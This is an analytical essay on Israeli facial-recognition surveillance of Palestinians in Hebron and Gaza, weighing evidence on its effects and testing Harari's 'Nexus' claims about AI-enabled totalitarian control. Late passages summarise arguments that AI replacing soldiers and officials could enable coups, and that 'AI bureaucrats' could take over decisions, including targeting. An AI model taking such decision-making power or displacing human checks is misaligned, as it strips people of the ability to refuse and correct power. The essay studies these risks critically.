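In July 2024, the International Court of Justice issued a non-binding advisory opinion that found Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory unlawful and said it must end as rapidly as possible. The court also found that Israel's laws and measures maintain a near-complete separation between settlers and Palestinians in the West Bank, in breach of Article 3 of the convention against racial discrimination. That article prohibits "racial segregation and apartheid", but the court did not specify which of the two it meant, and the judges' separate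 opinions disagree about it. The court rejected the protection of settlers as a justification for treating Palestinians differently because the settlements are illegal, which undermines the official purpose of the restrictions in H2. Israel rejected the opinion. The court did not assess Red Wolf or Blue Wolf, so its opinion supports Amnesty on the system of restrictions but does not address the argument about one-to-many identification.

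### Has it prevented attacks?

There appears to be no published measure of attacks that Blue Wolf or Red Wolf prevented. The Shin Bet announces yearly totals of attacks it says it has foiled across the West Bank, but does not say which ones facial recognition helped to stop. When Goodfriend pressed Tirza for specific examples of the benefits, he gave none, answering that Israel had learned to control people "with automatic systems, to reduce terrorism". An army may have good reasons to keep individual cases secret, but Tirza is a retired general who sells the technology and has a strong incentive to mention a success.

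Facial recognition can plausibly lead to the arrest of a wanted man, deter an attacker who expects the army to identify him, or help investigators afterwards. It can't reveal what someone intends to do, and a database of known suspects will miss a teenager with a clean record and a knife in his pocket. He gets a green light, though the metal detector may stop him. According to the checkpoint commander, wanted men took another route. That may protect the street behind the checkpoint, but the men remain at large.

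Goodfriend concludes that the technology failed, citing a wave of attacks in Israel that followed in spring 2022. By her figures, Palestinian attackers killed 29 Israelis that year and Israeli forces killed 167 Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. This is weak evidence about Hebron, because Arab citizens of Israel, who would not have been in a database of West Bank Palestinians, carried out the first two attacks of the wave.

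### The shooting of October 2026

On 23 October 2026, four days before an Israeli election, two Palestinian gunmen from Hebron killed two soldiers and wounded three others at Judea Junction, a checkpoint near the city. Soldiers shot both gunmen dead. Naharnet's *Two Israeli soldiers killed, 3 others wounded in West Bank attack* (2026) reports that the army said its troops had prevented an attack on civilians, and that its chief of staff said a large quantity of ammunition in the gunmen's vehicle was meant for something bigger. The soldiers had left their post to check vehicles near the junction when the gunmen opened fire, according to the Hebrew news site Walla's *הותר לפרסום*. Nothing published so far shows whether a camera had recognised either man, or whether either had a security record.

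It is tempting to read the attack as proof that surveillance doesn't work, or the ammunition as proof that the checkpoint did. One attack can't settle the matter, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a district suffers four serious attacks a year on average, independently of one another, and that effective surveillance would halve the number. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then:

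- 1 − e⁻⁴, or about 98 per cent, if surveillance has no effect
- 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent, if it prevents half of all attacks

An attack is nearly as likely whether or not the surveillance works, so a single attack is weak evidence either way. A quiet year is also weak evidence, because even if the surveillance were useless, about one year in four would have two attacks or fewer. A proper test would need many years of data, preferably from similar towns with and without the cameras. It would also have to separate the cameras' effect from that of other changes, above all the much stricter closures since October 2023.

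The response to the attack is better evidence about Tirza's promise to leave everyone else alone. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered a cordon around Hebron and a full closure of the West Bank, the fourth time in a month that Israel had imposed restrictions across the territory. *IDF launches dayslong Hebron operation after terror attack kills 2 soldiers* (Bloemhof, 2026) describes searches at dozens of sites and movement restricted to designated checkpoints. Israel also ordered West Bank crossings to close on election day (Euronews, *Israel orders West Bank crossings to close on election day*, 2026).

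Within two days the army had displaced about 1,200 Palestinians from two neighbourhoods near the checkpoint, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 1,000 Palestinians displaced by IDF terror response in Hebron*. The army said it was looking for terrorists and weapons and would demolish buildings. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel objected that no evidence linked the houses to the gunmen. A six-month-old baby with a lung infection waited two days for a transfer from a hospital in Ramallah to Hebron. The authorities had records on virtually every adult in the city but still chose measures that affected everyone.

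### The lesson of 7 October

Many Israelis lost some faith in this kind of technology on 7 October 2023, when Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people. Israel had completed a new barrier around Gaza less than two years earlier, with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. Hamas used drones to knock out cameras, guns and communication towers, then broke through at dozens of points. Within days, Israeli security officials told The New York Times that relying too much on this equipment was one cause of the disaster. Commanders had trusted the barrier and kept too few soldiers behind it. The criticism is relevant to Hebron because parts of the system there come from Gaza and officials also hope it will let them use fewer soldiers.

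Defenders of the technology reply that the sensors worked and people ignored what they showed. Soldiers who watched the camera feeds reported Hamas fighters rehearsing near the fence, but their superiors dismissed the warnings. Intelligence officers had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before and judged it too ambitious. The defenders therefore blame the failure on poor judgement and argue that an army with fewer cameras would have seen even less.

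The reply is right about the warnings but doesn't explain why so few troops were behind the fence. The comparison with Hebron also has limits, because soldiers at an H2 checkpoint deal with individuals or small groups, while thousands of fighters stormed the Gaza barrier. If someone destroyed every camera at Checkpoint 56, the guards could go back to checking cards by hand. They could no longer do so only if the army had used the cameras as a reason to withdraw the guards.

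## Why is Hebron called a precedent for AI-enabled control, and does the comparison hold?

Harari's *Nexus*, a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, discusses Israeli surveillance of Palestinians only briefly. That surveillance is one example in a longer argument, made mainly in chapter 7, about how many people it takes to watch everybody else.

### Harari's argument

According to the Buenos Aires Times' *‘Totalitarian potential’* (2024), Harari told journalists that authoritarian rulers control politics and the army but leave people some freedom in private, while totalitarian rulers try to control every part of life. Hitler and Stalin tried, but they could not follow everyone constantly. Harari told Bolívar (2025), who interviewed him for the magazine *Ethic*, that Stalin would have needed some 400 million agents to watch 200 million citizens. Somebody would also have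 had to read all the agents' reports. The agents would have needed watching too, a point that SuperSummary's study guide, *Nexus*, traces to page 233 of the book.

Computers remove both limits. Phones and cameras collect the information without an agent, and software searches it for patterns. Harari writes that this may make it possible, for the first time in history, to "completely annihilate privacy" (quoted in Business Today's *From living rooms to borders*, 2024).

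Harari writes that the extreme cases of surveillance come from emergencies such as the Covid-19 pandemic and from places that governments treat as exceptions, including Xinjiang, Kashmir and the US-Mexico border. His book also lists the occupied Palestinian territories, though Business Today leaves them out. But he argues that the same tools are now part of normal life in London and New York as much as in Belarus and Zimbabwe.

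Harari is blunter in interviews. In Speak Up magazine's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), he says Israel "is building a total surveillance regime in the occupied Palestinian territories", with cameras, drones and software "following everybody all the time". He doesn't mention Hebron, Red Wolf or Blue Wolf in that interview. Hebron is the best-documented part of what he describes, so it is a fair place to test the argument, but calling Hebron itself a precedent goes a step beyond his words.

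### Who else uses the case

Human Rights Watch made the comparison three years earlier, within weeks of The Washington Post's report on Blue Wolf. In its *Mass Surveillance Fuels Oppression* (2021), a researcher on China calls Blue Wolf "eerily familiar" and compares it to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. The platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras and officials' visits, and flags people for the police to investigate.

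The journalist Antony Loewenstein makes the stronger claim in *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023) that Israel tests surveillance and weapons on Palestinians and then sells them abroad. "You can export the tools of occupation," he says on a podcast (Hayes, *Israel’s Tools of Occupation Are Tested on Palestine and Exported Globally*).

Hebron seldom appears in writing about the risks of advanced AI. Authors usually cite Xinjiang as a real example of AI-enabled repression, as Feldstein (2022) does in *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*. That choice is reasonable because Xinjiang is far larger and researchers can study leaked police files and the code of an official app.

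### Gaza and the photographs in Amazon's cloud

Gaza is the clearest case of the methods spreading. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Israeli military intelligence was using facial recognition there, with Google Photos and software from Corsight, a Tel Aviv company. The programme began as a search for hostages and widened to anyone suspected of ties to Hamas. Soldiers set up cameras at checkpoints on the road Palestinians were taking to flee south. In November 2023 they pulled the poet Mosab Abu Toha out of the crowd after the software wrongly flagged him. He said they beat and interrogated him before releasing him two days later. Intelligence officers told the newspaper that Corsight's software performed poorly on grainy footage and partly hidden faces.

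On 16 November 2026, The Guardian reported that Amazon's cloud held 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank. They came from an army department called Rolling Stone. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the department told Amazon that it was uploading them to use Rekognition, the company's image-analysis tool. The data centre storing them is near Tel Aviv. Ynet reports that the department is named after the army's central database on Palestinians.

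Ynet points out that The Guardian did not show the leaked documents. The army photographed people at checkpoints in Gaza after its ground invasion, but it is unclear whether those are the pictures it uploaded. The 3.5 million photographs may show fewer than 3.5 million people, because an archive can hold many photographs of one face. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short digest of Haaretz's coverage, says it is also unclear whether the system ever became operational. The archive covers the West Bank, so it may include pictures from Hebron, but no published account says that it does.

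Neither Amazon nor the army denied the upload in their responses. Amazon said it has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent, but it denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices. The army told The Jerusalem Post that it doesn't comment on contracts or services related to operational needs.

The most detailed criticism of the report is Truzman (2026), *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, published by HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor. Truzman makes four main points:

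- Rekognition returns a similarity score, not a verdict. For public-safety uses, Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99 per cent and a human check.
- The Guardian does not say whether the army treated a score as a lead or as grounds for detention.
- The false identifications it mentions came from Corsight's programme, not from Amazon's.
- Both reporters worked on *NAZA*, a Guardian-produced film about the killing of Palestinian civilians, and the newspaper mentions this only in a note at the end.

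The third point is correct, and it matters because readers could easily blame the wrong product. The second is a real gap, which also affects the account of what Rekognition was used for. The Jerusalem Post says the army used it to identify both hostages and terrorism suspects. Truzman says The Guardian links it only to the hostages and mentions only unspecified "facial recognition technology" for the suspects. Truzman quotes The Guardian's wording and is probably right.

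The point about scores is weaker, because all facial recognition uses scores, including Red Wolf, and Amazon's advice is not evidence of the threshold the army chose. The reporters have an interest in the story because of the film, but readers can take that into account, and the army could easily have rebutted them if the documents were false.

### Has it reached ordinary life?

The same army was attacking Gaza, so the use of facial recognition there is little evidence for Harari's last step, in which surveillance becomes normal everywhere. Some equipment has certainly moved from military use to ordinary policing. Essex Police in England have used Corsight's software in vans that scan shoppers' faces against a watchlist. But Corsight's software has no known connection to Hebron, and a watchlist of suspects is very different from a register of everyone allowed to enter a street. London's police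 also tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, three years before the first reports of it in the West Bank.

Israel also imports surveillance technology. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker that grew on contracts in Xinjiang, had more than 54,000 camera networks in Israel by 2021, including over 35,000 in Tel Aviv, according to Byler and Ketter (2024). These networks include ordinary cameras as well as smart ones, and most presumably watch shops and car parks. Still, the figures weaken the claim that the technology starts in Palestine and spreads from there. Cameras and matching software are general products that many countries developed at about the same time. Hebron is distinctive because a resident needs the army's permission to walk home, and nobody has shown that another government copied that rule from Israel.

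### Can the suppliers stop it?

In August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, found evidence for parts of the report, and on 25 September disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It reviewed its own business records and did not read the customer's data. Amazon could presumably do the same, so its lack of "visibility" is a poor excuse for not investigating.

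The effect was limited, however. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the archive out of Microsoft's data centre, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching for criminal investigations in 2020 and extended the ban indefinitely a year later, but that ban doesn't apply to armies.

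Matching faces also needs very little computing. A face template of 512 numbers is about two kilobytes, so templates for all 33,000 Palestinians in H2 would take up about 70 megabytes, and those for 3.5 million photographs about 7 gigabytes. An ordinary phone can hold that, and good face-matching software is free to download. The army needs a large cloud to store and quickly process millions of original pictures, video and phone calls. If a cloud supplier withdraws, that archive can become slower and more expensive to run, but checkpoints could still recognise residents.

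### Does software replace the watchers?

Hebron fits awkwardly with the argument that AI-enabled control saves labour, because the system needed soldiers to enrol people and operate the turnstile. Some of those soldiers later spoke out. A former soldier named Ori told openDemocracy how the army controls Palestinians: "We make them feel like we are everywhere." Soldiers on foot did much of the work of creating that feeling.

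Xinjiang doesn't fit much better. While building their surveillance platform, the authorities there also hired tens of thousands of extra police and sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of mostly Muslim families. In both places, the authorities increased human surveillance along with the technology.

The best reply is that a government has to enrol each person only once. After a soldier has linked a face to a number, recognising that person again takes almost no extra work. Most governments don't need soldiers for the first step, since they already hold passport and identity-card photographs of nearly all adults.

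Iran is the most plausible case of software replacing police. The law requiring women to cover their hair dates back to the 1979 revolution, but Harari says the state could not put a policeman on every street, and that women argued with the ones it had. Now cameras detect uncovered women in cars, and a text message announces the penalty, which can be the loss of the car. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* highlights this as an example the book describes in detail.

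Harari overstates the role of AI when he concludes that the authority to punish these women is "in the hands of the AI". The message goes to the car's registered owner, whom a number-plate reader can identify without facial recognition, and officials decided what the penalty would be. Iran also relies on human informers, whose reports an app speeds up. United Nations investigators reported in 2025 that police and approved volunteers can use the app, Nazer, to report cars with unveiled women in them.

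The need for people also matters because nearly everything the public knows about Red Wolf comes from soldiers who used it, and a system with fewer operators would have fewer witnesses. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue more generally that even dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse, and that AI that did these people's jobs would remove that check. Hebron only weakly supports the first claim, since soldiers mostly spoke out after they had left the army, and the cameras stayed up.

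### How complete is the control?

"Following everybody all the time" overstates the surveillance in Hebron. Wanted men reportedly avoided the checkpoint, and the army still needed a curfew to control all of H2 in January 2026.

For people who have to use the checkpoint, control can be nearly complete even with mediocre software, because walls and turnstiles force them past a camera. Suppose the software fails to recognise a resident one time in ten, and she passes twice a day. If the failures are independent, the chance that it misses her on all ten passes of a five-day week is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. They won't be quite independent, since a bad stored photograph can fail every time. Better software makes no difference for someone who climbs over a wall instead of using the checkpoint.

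Harari's defenders can also answer that total surveillance was never necessary, because residents who don't know what the cameras can do already behave as if someone were always watching. This is a good reply about fear, but it gives less support to the idea that AI has brought something new, because a dummy camera can have the same effect as long as people believe it works.

### Does an occupation tell us about a state's own citizens?

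Unlike Israelis, Palestinians in Hebron cannot vote for the government that controls the cameras, so surveillance of them faces fewer checks. The Washington Post noted in 2021 that a proposal by Israeli law enforcement to put facial-recognition cameras in public places inside Israel had met strong opposition, including from the government's own privacy agency. During the pandemic, the government had the Shin Bet trace infections through citizens' phones with a tool built for counterterrorism. The High Court restricted this after a year, but no comparable ruling has restricted Blue Wolf.

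Hebron is poor evidence of what a democracy will do to its voters, but the protection inside Israel is weaker than it looks. The pandemic tracking turned a security tool on citizens, as Harari describes. In September 2023 a committee of ministers backed a bill to let police use facial recognition in public places, which its supporters presented as an answer to violent crime in Arab towns. Israel's biometric identity-card law, after years of protest, lets citizens keep their fingerprints out of the national database but not their photographs.

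Many governments face no such opposition. Volinz (2025) argues in *Authoritarian Surveillance* that such surveillance is no longer exceptional, and Feldstein likewise finds risks under every type of regime. In Xinjiang, the authorities watch China's own citizens.

The best measurement of how facial recognition affects a state's own population also comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared more than 9,000 episodes of unrest reported in the news with almost three million government purchasing contracts. It found that local authorities bought more facial recognition for their police after unrest in their area.

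It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. The economists got around this by using the weather, since people protest more on good days and the weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Good weather led to less unrest where the authorities had bought more facial recognition than where they had bought less. The firms that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, including for commercial customers, so repression and innovation reinforced each other. News reports are an imperfect measure of protests in a country with censorship, but this evidence is much stronger than anything published about Hebron.

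*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a follow-up by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy this technology from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. It found no such bias in AI exports from the United States. If automated control is spreading from one country, the evidence suggests that country is China.

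### A face matcher and an AI that decides

Harari's largest claim is about AI that makes its own decisions, which Hebron doesn't have. In the prologue to *Nexus*, quoted at length in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a reader's collection of passages, he writes that the "totalitarian potential of nonhuman intelligence" threatens everyone, and that people who single out China, Russia or the United States misunderstand the danger. He describes AI as an agent that makes decisions, and a printing press or an atom bomb as a tool. By that definition Red Wolf is a tool, since it usually relays a decision that an official has already made.

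Harari's interview with *Noema*, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, offers a better link between the two. He says we should worry less about robot rebellions than about "AI bureaucrats", programs inside banks, armies and hospitals that take over decisions clerks used to make. Hebron already has a bureaucracy that keeps files and security ratings. If the army let a program assign the ratings, the cameras and turnstiles could stay as they are, and the soldier at the screen might not notice the change.

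This is still a forecast, and the nearest real evidence is Israel's use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Harari told *Noema* that one camp says officers simply approve what the software selects, while another says analysts check every case thoroughly. He was not sure which to believe, and thought practice had probably changed during the war. He also gives an argument against his own fear. A government that puts all its information into one AI will get mistakes, and if it has silenced its courts and newspapers, nothing will correct them. That may well bring the government down eventually, but it would not help people the system rates wrongly in the meantime.

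Face matching also does not remove the second of Harari's old limits, the shortage of people to read the reports. Language models are much better suited to reading them. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had been training one on a huge collection of Palestinians' intercepted calls and messages, so that officers could ask it questions about particular people. It was unclear at the time whether the unit had begun using the model.
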